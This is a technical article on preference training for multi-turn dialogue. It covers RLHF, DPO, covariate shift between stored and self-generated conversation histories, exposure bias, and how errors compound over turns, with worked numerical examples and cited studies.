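# Multi-Turn Dialogue Alignment and Covariate Shift

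## How preference training treats a conversation

Multi-turn dialogue alignment trains language models to behave as people want over a whole conversation rather than in a single reply. Most developers use methods that grew out of a simpler task, in which someone judges a model's single answer to a single prompt. To apply these methods to dialogue, developers usually train on stored conversations in which another model, or an earlier version of the same one, wrote the assistant's side. Once released, the model continues conversations that its own earlier replies have shaped. These may differ from the stored ones, and statisticians call such a change in inputs between training and use covariate shift. Conversations are also often judged only at the end, when it is hard to tell which reply led to the judgement.

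### Learning from preferences

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability. The product of these probabilities over the tokens in a reply is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with reply $y$. In reinforcement learning, where a system improves through trial and reward, a rule for choosing outputs in this way is called a policy. The learner is the policy being trained. The reference policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a fixed model, which for now is the model from which training starts. Dialogue researchers also use the term for the model that wrote the training conversations, which may be a different model.

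The reward usually comes from a second network. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, had contractors rank between four and nine replies to the same prompt, and then broke each ranking into pairs. On these pairs they trained a reward model, which takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, turns two such numbers into a probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$:

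$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to prefer either one. If the rewards differ by 1, the rater has about a 73 percent chance of preferring the reply with the higher reward, and if they differ by 2, about an 88 percent chance. Training adjusts the network to make the raters' recorded preferences as probable as possible. A probability suits the data better than a fixed rule would, because raters disagree. The InstructGPT contractors, for example, agreed with each other about 73 percent of the time. The formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so adding the same constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt doesn't change the probabilities.

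Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits a reward model to the preference pairs, then trains the learner against that model's scores. The learner writes a new reply to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring replies more likely. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an algorithm that keeps each update small. They describe the setting as a "bandit environment", a term that comes from slot machines. Each episode ends after the learner replies to a prompt and receives a reward, and the reply has no influence on the next prompt.

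A learner that chases a reward model too hard can exploit its errors. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, showed this at Anthropic by splitting their comparisons in half and fitting one reward model to each half. They trained policies against one of the two and scored them with both. The scores agreed at first and later came apart, with the model that had taken no part in training giving the lower marks. The usual protection is a KL penalty (for Kullback-Leibler divergence), a cost for moving away from the reference policy. The learner then maximizes

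$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big), \qquad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as the learner favours replies that the reference policy would rarely give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily this divergence is penalised. The penalty's effect varies in practice. Bai and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.001 and suspected that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

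For direct preference optimization (DPO) the penalty is indispensable, because the method follows from it. The penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results to sum to one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) turns this around and expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x)$. The rescaling term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, which nobody can compute, but it is the same for both replies to a prompt and so drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with no separate reward model:

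$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

In standard DPO, the model generates no replies during training, because both replies in each pair come from an existing dataset. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a comparison of preference datasets, describes DPO as the most widely adopted preference alignment method and attributes this to its simplicity and efficiency.

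### The conversation as a decision process

Suppose a user writes that a printer has stopped working, and the assistant sends a general list of fixes. The user says they have tried them all, so the assistant suggests reinstalling the driver. The user then mentions that the trouble began when a new router arrived, and the assistant explains how to connect the printer to the new network.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, give a notation for such exchanges. The user's message at turn $h$ is $x_h$ and the assistant's reply is $y_h$. The history, or state, is everything before the reply now due. It begins as the user's first message, and each turn adds one reply and one new message:

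$$s_1 = x_1, \qquad s_h = (s_{h-1},\, y_{h-1},\, x_h) \quad \text{for } h > 1$$

The policy draws $y_h$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)$, and the user answers with $x_{h+1}$, drawn from a distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$. This repeats for $H$ assistant turns, where the horizon $H$ is 3 in the printer example. The reward $r(s_{H+1})$ is given only at the end, for the complete transcript $s_{H+1}$.

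Dialogue differs from ordinary text generation in the distribution $T$. When a model writes a single reply, it appends each new token to the existing text, so the next state is certain. In dialogue, a user may answer the same reply in many ways, and the learner does not control which. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) treats single-turn RLHF as the special case $H = 1$, in which the user does not answer.

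Every training example needs a conversation history, and the process that produces that history is called the roll-in. *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* (2019) defines the roll-in policy as whatever determines the states on which the learner trains. If the learner talks to users up to turn $h$, the history comes from $d_h^{\pi}$, the distribution of turn-$h$ histories under its own policy $\pi$. Reading a partial conversation from a file is also a roll-in, one that someone else performed earlier. A rollout instead starts from a history and a reply and continues the conversation to its end.

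The roll-in and the rollout can come from different models. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) describes standard PPO as using the learner for both, and proposes a variant in which a separate guide policy produces the roll-in and the learner produces only the rollout. The common label "on-policy", meaning generated by the current learner, is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to the history, the reply or the rollout.

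Combining a borrowed roll-in with a fresh rollout requires a reset, which means restarting from a stored partial conversation. Elsewhere in reinforcement learning this is a strong assumption, since a robot that has knocked over a glass cannot go back to the moment before. A language model can restart from $s_h$ any number of times, given the transcript up to that point. *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF* (2024) uses this in an algorithm that restarts the learner from states in the preference data instead of always from the beginning. But a real user remembers the first attempt, so continuing the conversation from $s_h$ a second time requires a new person or a user simulator, which is a language model playing the user.

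The value of a reply made at turn $h$ is its Q-value, the expected final reward if the assistant gives that reply and policy $\pi$ handles everything after it:

$$Q_h^{\pi}(s_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(s_{H+1}) \mid s_h,\, y_h,\, \text{then } \pi\big]$$

Say the reward is 1 if the printer works at the end and 0 if it does not. If opening with "Has anything changed recently?" leads to a working printer in eight conversations out of ten, that question has a Q-value of 0.8. The general list of fixes might have a Q-value of 0.5. These values depend on the policy and the population of users. For example, the question would have a lower Q-value under a policy that ignored the user's answer. At the last turn, there are no later turns to average over, so the Q-value is the reward.

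### Training on the last turn

Methods built for $H = 1$ can take in a longer conversation if one treats everything before the final reply as a single long prompt. Gao and colleagues call this a common first step when researchers apply single-turn methods to dialogue data, and note that the DPO paper handled Anthropic's conversations this way. For the printer, the prompt becomes

$$x = s_3 = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3)$$

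and the preference pair consists of two candidates for $y_3$, perhaps the network instructions and a second round of driver advice. Training makes the instructions more likely after this particular history. The list of fixes and the driver suggestion are only input. Counting their probabilities in the DPO loss would make no difference, because both members of the pair share $y_1$ and $y_2$, so the corresponding terms are equal and subtract to zero. No part of the update bears directly on whether the assistant should have opened with a question.

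Some developers train on more than the final reply. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an open language model, describes splitting a conversation with $n$ assistant messages into $n$ preference samples, each with the full history up to the reply in question. The printer conversation would yield three samples, with $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ as prompts. The model is then trained on the opening reply too, but only as a standalone answer to its prompt, without regard to how it affects the rest of the conversation.

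For Anthropic's dataset, Bai and colleagues showed crowdworkers two replies at every turn and had them pick one to continue with, which gave about four comparisons per conversation. The researchers then extracted the prompts, each with any preceding dialogue, and trained the policy to write one reply to each.

The conversion is popular for practical reasons. It works with existing software and with existing datasets, which need no new labelling. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) passes the preferred and the rejected conversation to TRL, a widely used training library, which extracts their shared prompt. The conversion also doesn't require a user to be present. In *TurnWise*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) say that multi-turn data remains scarce in open training recipes partly because users are difficult to simulate and real interactions are costly to collect. Their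 remedy, which needs no live conversation, is to take an existing single-turn prompt, have a model write related or reworded requests, and place these before it as earlier turns. The original prompt stays at the end, so any preference pair attached to it remains usable.

Conversation pairs are also easier to rank when they differ only in the last turn. If they differ in several places, one conversation may have the better second reply and the other the better third. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, limits the differences in its multi-turn pairs to the last turn for this reason. These pairs accounted for 10,000 of the roughly 260,000 prompts in the preference stage of the Instruct models, just under 4 percent.

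Adding even a small number of stacked conversations to the preference data seems to help. After Graf and colleagues added 10,000 of them to the data for a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, its answers late in a conversation beat its own answers to the same requests asked in isolation 41.2 percent of the time, compared with 35.0 percent before. But GPT-4, a stronger model, had written the earlier assistant turns in that test. The gain shows that the trained model handles long prompts containing another model's good replies better, but it is weak evidence about conversations in which the model wrote the earlier replies itself.

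### Whose history, and which turn

*From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sorts training methods by where the conversation histories come from. Static-context training takes them from stored logs, whereas in interactive training the learner produces them in conversation with a user or a simulator. Under the last-turn conversion, the learner may write the final reply itself, as it does in RLHF, without ever being trained on how a conversation continues after its own first reply.

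The stored histories also depend on how people collected them. In Anthropic's data, several generations of models wrote the assistant's turns, and crowdworkers chose which of two replies to continue from. They chose the better reply in the helpfulness conversations and the more harmful one in the adversarial conversations. Bai and colleagues regretted having crowdworkers choose the more harmful reply, because it left their models with no examples, beyond the first turn, of a sophisticated answer to a harmful request.

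Training on histories the learner generates itself may not always be best. In most formal analyses, the learner generates them at least part of the time, but *Non-Monotonic Sequential Text Generation* obtained its best results with roll-ins from an oracle, a policy with access to the correct answer, and cites earlier experiments with the same outcome. It suggests this is probably because a learner's own states are mostly noise early in training. None of these tasks involved a user who replies, so it remains open whether the same holds for dialogue.

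Another problem is deciding how much each reply contributed to the reward. Suppose the printer works in the end and the transcript scores well. The last reply contained the solution, but it depended on the user happening to mention the router, and a better opening might have brought that out two turns sooner. Rating each reply as it appears does not solve this problem. Lang and colleagues consider an assistant that lacks the information to answer well and can either answer anyway or ask for details. A rater cannot know which is better without seeing how the user responds and what the assistant does with that response. They therefore collect preferences between whole conversations, which reflect the eventual outcome but credit or blame all the replies together.

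The two problems can occur separately. A learner can generate every history itself but train only on the last reply, or it can start from stored histories and train each reply on the reward at the end of the conversation. Gao and colleagues include both arrangements among the baselines for their method, REFUEL, in which the learner generates the histories and trains replies at every turn on the final reward.

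## What covariate shift means in a conversation

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ now stand for the policy that wrote the assistant's turns in the stored conversations, whether or not training also starts from it. Training on these conversations draws its turn-$h$ histories from $d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}$. In use, the learner $\pi$ talks to people itself, so the histories come from $d_h^{\pi}$. There is covariate shift at turn $h$ if

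$$d_h^{\pi} \neq d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}} \quad \text{while} \quad g(s_h, y_h) \text{ stays the same,}$$

where $g(s_h, y_h)$ is how good the reply $y_h$ is after the history $s_h$. At turn 1 the two distributions agree, provided the users are the same, because the user writes first. From turn 2 on, every history contains at least one assistant reply, and they can differ. Wang and colleagues measure the gap by adding up the absolute differences in probability over all possible histories. The sum is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no history in common.

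If $g$ is the Q-value, it depends on who continues the conversation, so changing the learner can change $g$ and therefore which reply is best. The problem is then no longer covariate shift alone, because $g$ has changed too. To isolate covariate shift, one has to hold the users and the continuing policy fixed, or judge each reply by itself.

In a conversation, the learner's own replies cause covariate shift. Many other covariate shifts come from outside, as when a spam filter starts to receive a new kind of mail. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, call the kind a learner causes itself feedback-driven covariate shift and illustrate it with a self-driving car. In recordings of a human driver, the previous action almost always predicts the next one, so the car learns to repeat whatever it did last. It does well on further recordings, where the previous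 action was the human's, but on the road the previous action is its own, so one mistaken touch of the brake leads it to keep braking.

In *Replicating Complex Dialogue Policy of Humans via Offline Imitation Learning*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply the term to dialogue systems that imitate people, such as a seller recommending films, so the reference policy is human. They argue that slight differences in one utterance cause large differences in later ones. However, they test the system by having it predict the next action in held-out human conversations. People wrote all the preceding turns, so the scores don't measure how the system would do after its own replies.

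### One model, two scores

Take a conversation with two assistant turns. The reference policy gives a flawed first reply 5 percent of the time, and the learner does so 30 percent of the time. The learner's second reply is good with probability 0.95 after a clean first turn and 0.40 after a flawed one. Its second-turn score depends on whose first turns precede it:

$$\text{reference histories:} \quad 0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.40 = 0.9225$$

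$$\text{its own histories:} \quad 0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.40 = 0.785$$

The learner scores 92.3 percent in one test and 78.5 percent in the other, though it is the same model and behaves identically after any given first turn. Only the mix of first turns differs. The gap is a product:

$$(0.30 - 0.05) \times (0.95 - 0.40) = 0.1375$$

The harm from covariate shift depends on how much more often the learner's conversation histories contain a flaw than the training histories do, and on how much worse the learner performs after a flaw. If either difference is zero, the shift does no harm.

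Flawed histories are six times as common in use as in the stored conversations (0.30 divided by 0.05). Spencer and colleagues use the largest such ratio to judge how serious a shift is. If the ratio is finite, an evaluator who knows it can reweight the stored results and recover the 78.5 percent. If the reference policy never gives a flawed first reply, the ratio is infinite, and the stored test gives 95 percent even if the learner fails every time after a flaw.

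In *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2021), Li, Gao and colleagues measured a gap of this kind in four question-answering models. They used stored conversations in which one person asks about a passage and another answers. They ran each model twice, first with the human's earlier answers in the history and then with the model's own. The score was F1, which measures word overlap with the human's answer. The best model, ExCorD, fell from 67.7 to 61.2, and another, GraphFlow, fell from 64.9 to 49.6. GraphFlow beat a simpler baseline on human histories, so a developer comparing the two that way would have chosen it. But it lost to the baseline on self-written histories, and again when people talked to both models and judged the answers.

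A gap between two such scores can have more than one cause. In the example, the learner's 0.40 may be low because it never practised recovering from a flaw, or because a flawed history would be hard for any model. Training on its own histories can help only with the lack of practice. *MT-Eval* (Kwan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar ambiguity. On tasks that require a model to remember earlier instructions, Mixtral, an open model, scored 3.21 out of 10 with its own replies in the history and 7.11 with replies that GPT-4 had written and people had checked. GPT-4 scored 9.71 with its own replies and 9.89 with the checked ones. *MT-Eval* attributes Mixtral's gap both to the lack of errors in the checked replies and to the examples they give of how to do the task.

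### Who wrote what

Several other problems resemble covariate shift in the histories. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who wrote the history, the replies being compared, the rollout and the user's turns.

| Arrangement | History | Replies compared | Rollout | User's turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on the last turn | Reference policy | Stored, often from other models | None | Users in the logs |
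| RLHF on stored prompts | Reference policy | Learner | None | Users in the logs |
| Rollouts from stored histories | Reference policy | Learner | Learner | Users in the logs, then a simulator |
| Interactive training | Learner | Learner | Learner | Simulator or people |
| Use | Learner | Learner | Learner | Real users |

The shift defined above depends on the history column. DPO on stored pairs also has a mismatch in the replies, because it may teach the learner to prefer one of two answers, neither of which the learner would have given. These off-policy replies can cause problems even at the first turn, where the histories cannot differ. RLHF on stored prompts has on-policy replies but off-policy histories.

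Changes in users are a separate source of covariate shift in the statistician's sense. Suppose a company trains a support assistant on conversations with engineers and then releases it to the public. The histories will differ because the users' messages differ, even if the learner and the reference policy are identical. Having the learner write the assistant's turns would not remove this shift. The best reply may also change if the public is less able to answer a technical question. Wang and colleagues distinguish policy-induced shift from simulator-induced shift, which arises when a simulator stands in for real users.

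Covariate shift can also affect the reward model, since a trained learner may write text unlike anything in the reward model's comparisons. The true quality of a reply does not change, but its score may be wrong. Bai and colleagues saw the scores of their two reward models diverge in this way while training on single replies. Self-generated histories do not solve this problem and may worsen it, since the reward model then has to score whole transcripts that the learner wrote. Gao and colleagues, for example, score such transcripts with an existing reward model, which they do not train further.

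Finally, a model may do worse late in a conversation merely because the conversation is long. Graf and colleagues found that win rates fell as the number of turns grew. Every model continued from the same GPT-4 replies, so a change of author cannot explain the decline. Kwan and colleagues inserted six unrelated turns into conversations about a document. Qwen-chat-14B scored 6.18 when the turns came before the document and 5.17 when they came between the document and the questions. Distance from the relevant text mattered more than the number of turns, although GPT-4 was hardly affected either way. Kwan and colleagues also read the 200 replies that had lost the most points compared with a single-turn version of the task. In 49.5 percent of them the model had ignored an earlier instruction, and in 48 percent errors from earlier turns had misled it. Only the second kind of failure suggests that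 it matters who wrote the history, so a falling score over a conversation does not by itself measure covariate shift.

### Exposure bias

Researchers on text generation had studied the same mismatch within a single text. A language model usually learns to predict each token from the real text before it, which is called teacher forcing. When it generates text, it predicts each token from its own earlier output. This difference is called exposure bias, and researchers worry that one bad token creates an unfamiliar context, which makes the next token worse. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) shows that teacher forcing is equivalent to behaviour cloning, or learning to copy an expert's recorded actions, if the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. The same description fits dialogue if each action is a whole reply.

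A training method can remove exposure bias within a reply but not across replies. In RLHF on stored prompts, the learner generates each token of the final reply after its own previous tokens, as it does in deployment. But the earlier replies in the prompt come from the reference policy, whereas in deployment the learner would have written them.

Evidence on how much exposure bias matters is mixed. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had a model trained on Wikipedia continue passages whose first 20 to 60 words were either real or generated by the model. They divided the quality or diversity score of continuations after real openings by the score after the model's own. The ratios lay between 0.998 and 1.008 and hardly grew with the length of the opening. When they shuffled the words of real openings, the corresponding ratio rose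 to between 1.06 and 1.10, which shows that the measure can detect the effect of a damaged opening. They conclude that the model can recover from flaws in its context. They also warn against measuring exposure bias by comparing performance on training text and new text, because that comparison measures the ordinary generalization gap. Likewise, testing a dialogue model on new conversations by the same reference policy shows how well its training generalizes, but not what happens after its own replies.

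Arora and colleagues found a much larger effect in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They measured its error against a version further trained on Wikipedia, by comparing the two models' next-token probabilities. When GPT-2 sampled tokens at random, its total error on its own text was 39 percent higher than its error rate on real text would predict. When it always chose the most likely token, the total was 61 percent higher. The two studies may not conflict. Arora and colleagues followed texts of up to 512 tokens, and their error measure has no upper limit, so a few very bad contexts can dominate it. In the other study, He and colleagues scored short continuations mostly by their overlap with real text, which may miss such cases.

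Neither result carries over directly to dialogue, because users intervene between turns but not between tokens. A user may point out a mistake and help the model recover, or may respond to the mistake with a message unlike any in the stored conversations.

### Borderline cases

Suppose the learner generates two new replies to a stored history, continues both conversations to the end with a simulated user, and trains on the difference in reward. Almost everything is on-policy, but covariate shift remains because each training example still starts from a history that the reference policy generated. The learner's later turns affect the reward, but the update does not train its replies to histories that contain those turns.

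*User questions fixed in advance.* Gao and colleagues ran a simplified experiment in which the user's messages came from a dataset and did not depend on the assistant's replies. The learner then no longer affects the user's side of the history, but its own earlier replies are still in it, so there is still a shift. Stored questions can also stop making sense after the model's replies. In the conversations that Li and colleagues tested, one question asks for a band's first song and the next asks how it fared. If the model fails to name a song, "it" refers to nothing. They examined 100 conversations and found that 23 percent of the questions became invalid once the model's own answers replaced the human ones. For about a sixth of these, or 4 percent of all questions, the correct answer changed. This still fits the definition of covariate shift, since the history changed too, but it makes the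 stored answer wrong. But invalid questions seem to explain little of the fall in ExCorD's score. When Li and colleagues used software to find and rewrite questions with missing referents, the score rose only from 61.2 to 61.9, though the software missed about a quarter of these questions.

Wang and colleagues prove that the gap between the learner's and the reference policy's history distributions at any turn is at most the sum of the differences between the two policies at earlier turns. A learner that barely differs from the reference policy therefore faces little shift. If the learner's first reply were flawed 6 percent of the time instead of 30, the loss in the example would be about half a percentage point. Spencer and colleagues describe an "easy" regime in which the learner can copy the expert exactly and, given enough data, does. Preference training instead aims to make the learner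 better than the policy it started from, and success changes the histories.

A KL penalty limits this change only loosely. On Anthropic's conversations, the policies that Gao and colleagues trained ended with a divergence of about 16 to 18 from their starting model. At 16, text by the learner is typically several million times more probable under the learner than under the starting model. The penalty also measures divergence from that starting model, Meta's Llama-3-8B, but earlier Anthropic models wrote the stored replies, so the learner's histories could differ from the stored ones before training began.

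Differences between two models' earlier replies can have little effect on the next reply. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had each of nine models answer the last of ten questions about a passage, after a history written by itself or by one of the others. Among three GPT-5 models, switching the history's author changed the F1 score by at most 1.3 points out of 100. Some requests hardly depend on the history. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify user messages in real multi-turn conversations and found that 36.4 percent could be answered without the earlier turns. For these messages, even a large shift may do little harm, unless the model copies mistakes from earlier replies.

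*A shift that helps.* If the learner's first reply were flawed only 2 percent of the time, it would score 93.9 percent on its own histories, compared with 92.3 percent on the stored ones. This is still covariate shift because the distributions differ, but now testing on stored histories underestimates the learner's performance. Khraishi and colleagues found shifts in both directions. DeepSeek-v3.2 did worse after every other model's history than after its own, by up to 4.5 points, while Qwen-2.5-72B did better after every other model's. Most differences were small, and only 16 of the 72 pairings were statistically significant at the 95 percent level. The same paper reports larger effects on an instruction-following test, but that test's score also includes whether the earlier replies followed their instructions. When a stronger model writes the history, part of the gain therefore comes from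 that model's own replies.

*New Model, Old Habits* (Choi, Hwang et al., 2026) found the same asymmetry in agents that carry out linked tasks, such as a series of purchases. The small model Qwen3.5-4B completed about 35 percentage points more of its remaining shopping tasks after a history by a larger model from the same family than after its own. Strong models generally did worse after a weak model's history. The pattern held, with smaller effects, in runs where both histories had succeeded and failed at the same earlier tasks. The models also tended to adopt habits from the histories, such as how detailed their search queries were. Switching from logged histories to its own would therefore probably raise a strong learner's score if the logs came from a weaker model, and lower a weak learner's score if they came from a stronger one.

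## How the mismatch can grow with the number of turns

In the two-turn example, a flawed first reply could spoil only one later reply, but in a longer conversation it can spoil many. Each additional turn is also another chance for the first flaw to occur. Well before chatbots were trained on preferences, researchers in imitation learning, where a policy learns to copy an expert, worked out how fast the damage can grow.

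### Compounding errors in imitation learning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that errors can compound under behaviour cloning, so that the learner's shortfall grows with the square of the horizon. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner departs from the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states that the expert reaches. Over $H$ steps,

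$$\text{cost of learner} \leq \text{cost of expert} + H^2 \varepsilon$$

The learner makes its first mistake in a state like those in the recordings, so the recordings show how likely that mistake is. Afterwards it may be in states that they don't contain, and in the worst case it incurs the maximum loss of 1 at every remaining step. A first mistake at step 1 then leads to a loss of $H$, one at step 2 to a loss of $H-1$, and so on. The total is about $H^2\varepsilon/2$ if mistakes are equally likely at every step, and $H^2\varepsilon$ if they all happen at the first step.

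An assistant that makes a mistake with probability 0.02 at each turn and never recovers gives an average of 0.29 bad replies in a 5-turn conversation and 3.7 in a 20-turn one, almost 13 times as many for four times the length. If each mistake affected only its own turn, the averages would be 0.10 and 0.40. In very long conversations, the growth slows until it is roughly proportional to length, because the assistant has almost certainly failed already and each extra turn adds about one bad reply.

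No better bound holds in general. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a sequence-prediction problem in which the learner trains by teacher forcing. For a training error rate of 0.02, the paper's formula gives about 3.3 mistakes over 20 steps.

They also give conditions for linear growth. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most $uH\varepsilon$. If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ stays small for any horizon $H$. If a mistake is irreparable, $u$ can be as large as $H$, and the bound is quadratic again even though the learner trained on its own states. Recoverability alone is not enough for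 linear growth, because a learner that has seen only flawless recordings may not know how to repair its mistakes.

A learner therefore needs practice in its own states. Ross and Bagnell's first remedy, forward training, fits a separate policy for each step, in order, on the states that the earlier policies lead to. For a conversation of three turns this means three policies, but for long tasks it is impractical. DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), the algorithm that Ross and colleagues proposed, trains a single policy in rounds:

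1. The expert performs the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task, perhaps with the expert choosing some of the actions.
3. The expert labels every state visited with the action it would have taken there.
4. These examples join all the earlier ones, and the learner trains again on the whole collection.

The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation. After a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$, at least one policy has an extra cost of at most $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant. Here $\varepsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the states collected over $N$ rounds. If no available policy can copy the expert well in those states, $\varepsilon_N$ is large and the guarantee is weak.

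DAgger needs an expert who can supply the right action in any state. Preference data contain no such expert, but a stronger model can serve as one, and researchers have tried this with agents that repair software. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) converted the trajectories of student and expert agents into vectors and found that the mismatch grew over the course of a trajectory, which can last up to 80 turns. They then had the student begin each task and the expert take over at a random turn within the first 30, and trained the student only on the expert's part. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, the resulting models did 13 to 14 percent better, in relative terms, than models trained on complete expert trajectories.

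Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, mixed the teacher and student turn by turn, reducing the teacher's share as training went on, and used the teacher's action as the target at every turn. Their 4-billion-parameter student solved 27.3 percent of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 22.9 percent after training on the teacher's own trajectories. On histories the student had produced, its divergence from the teacher stayed near 0.10 with DAgger. With teacher trajectories alone, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126, apparently because further training on the teacher's histories made the student a worse copy of the teacher on its own. These experiments support the diagnosis but not a particular rate of growth, since a gap that widens over a trajectory is compatible with both linear and quadratic growth. A code repository also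 responds to mistakes differently than a user does.

### From small deviations to a gap in reward

Wang and colleagues carry the argument over to dialogue with a theorem that needs no expert and compares any two policies. Here these are the learner $\pi$ and the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Two quantities enter the proof, the deviation $\delta_h$ between their replies at turn $h$ and the gap $\Delta_h$ between their histories:

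$$\delta_h = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}} \sum_y \big|\pi(y \mid s) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\big|, \qquad \Delta_h = \sum_s \big|d_h^{\pi}(s) - d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}(s)\big|$$

The probability of reaching history $s$ and then giving reply $y$ is $d_h(s)\,\pi(y \mid s)$. The difference between the two policies in this probability splits into two parts:

$$d_h^{\pi}\,\pi - d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\pi_{\text{ref}} = \big(d_h^{\pi} - d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big)\,\pi + d_h^{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,\big(\pi - \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

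Summed in absolute value over all histories and replies, the first part comes to $\Delta_h$, because the learner's reply probabilities add up to one, and the second comes to $\delta_h$. The user then answers. The same users talk to both policies, so their messages cannot widen the gap, and

$$\Delta_{h+1} \leq \Delta_h + \delta_h$$

The gap is zero at turn 1, so $\Delta_h$ is at most the sum of the earlier deviations, $\delta_1 + \dots + \delta_{h-1}$.

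Now suppose the assistant receives a reward at every turn, of size at most $R_{\max}$. The two policies' expected rewards at turn $h$ can differ by at most $R_{\max}(\Delta_h + \delta_h)$. When these differences are added up over the conversation, the deviation at turn 1 counts $H$ times, the one at turn 2 counts $H-1$ times, and the last one counts once. With $J$ for expected total reward, this is Wang and colleagues' Theorem 3.1:

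$$\big|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big| \leq R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} (H-h+1)\,\delta_h$$

If the deviation is 0.02 at every turn and the reward is at most 1 per turn, the bound for 5 turns is $0.02 \times (5+4+3+2+1) = 0.30$. For 20 turns it is $0.02 \times 210 = 4.2$, which is 14 times as large. A second theorem in the same paper gives a bound of the same form for errors in a simulated user.

### How much the theorem proves

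Wang and colleagues' theorem is weaker than their conclusion that errors in static-context training compound quadratically. It bounds the absolute difference in reward between the learner and the reference policy, each measured in its own conversations, so a learner that scores 4 points higher than the reference policy over 20 turns satisfies it as well as one that scores 4 points lower. The bound is zero if training leaves the learner unchanged. Preference training is supposed to produce a difference in reward, so a large bound is not evidence of harm. The theorem also doesn't include the training objective.

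The paper illustrates the result with a mathematics tutor whose small error at turn 1 leads to an unfamiliar conversation, where it makes larger errors at turns 2 and 3. The paper treats these later errors as large deviations, $\delta_2$ and $\delta_3$, but those terms are averages over the reference policy's histories, where the tutor's first error never happened. The later errors affect the bound only through the history gap $\Delta_h$, and the proof assumes the worst case for every history in that gap. The bound is therefore the same for a tutor that recovers perfectly and one that never recovers, if they behave alike on the stored histories.

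A deviation of 0.02 is also far smaller than preference training normally produces. The sum is over exact replies, so a learner that opens every reply with "Sure" where the reference policy always wrote "Certainly" has the maximum deviation of 2 from the first turn, though few users would care about the difference. The policies that Gao and colleagues trained moved so far from their starting model that their deviation per reply was probably close to 2. The bound rules out nothing at that size.

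The quadratic growth itself depends on a reward at every turn. Suppose instead that the conversation earns one reward at the end, again of size at most $R_{\max}$. The first two steps of the proof stay the same. In the third there is only one difference to count, the one at turn $H$:

$$\big|J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big| \leq R_{\max}(\Delta_H + \delta_H) \leq R_{\max} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \delta_h$$

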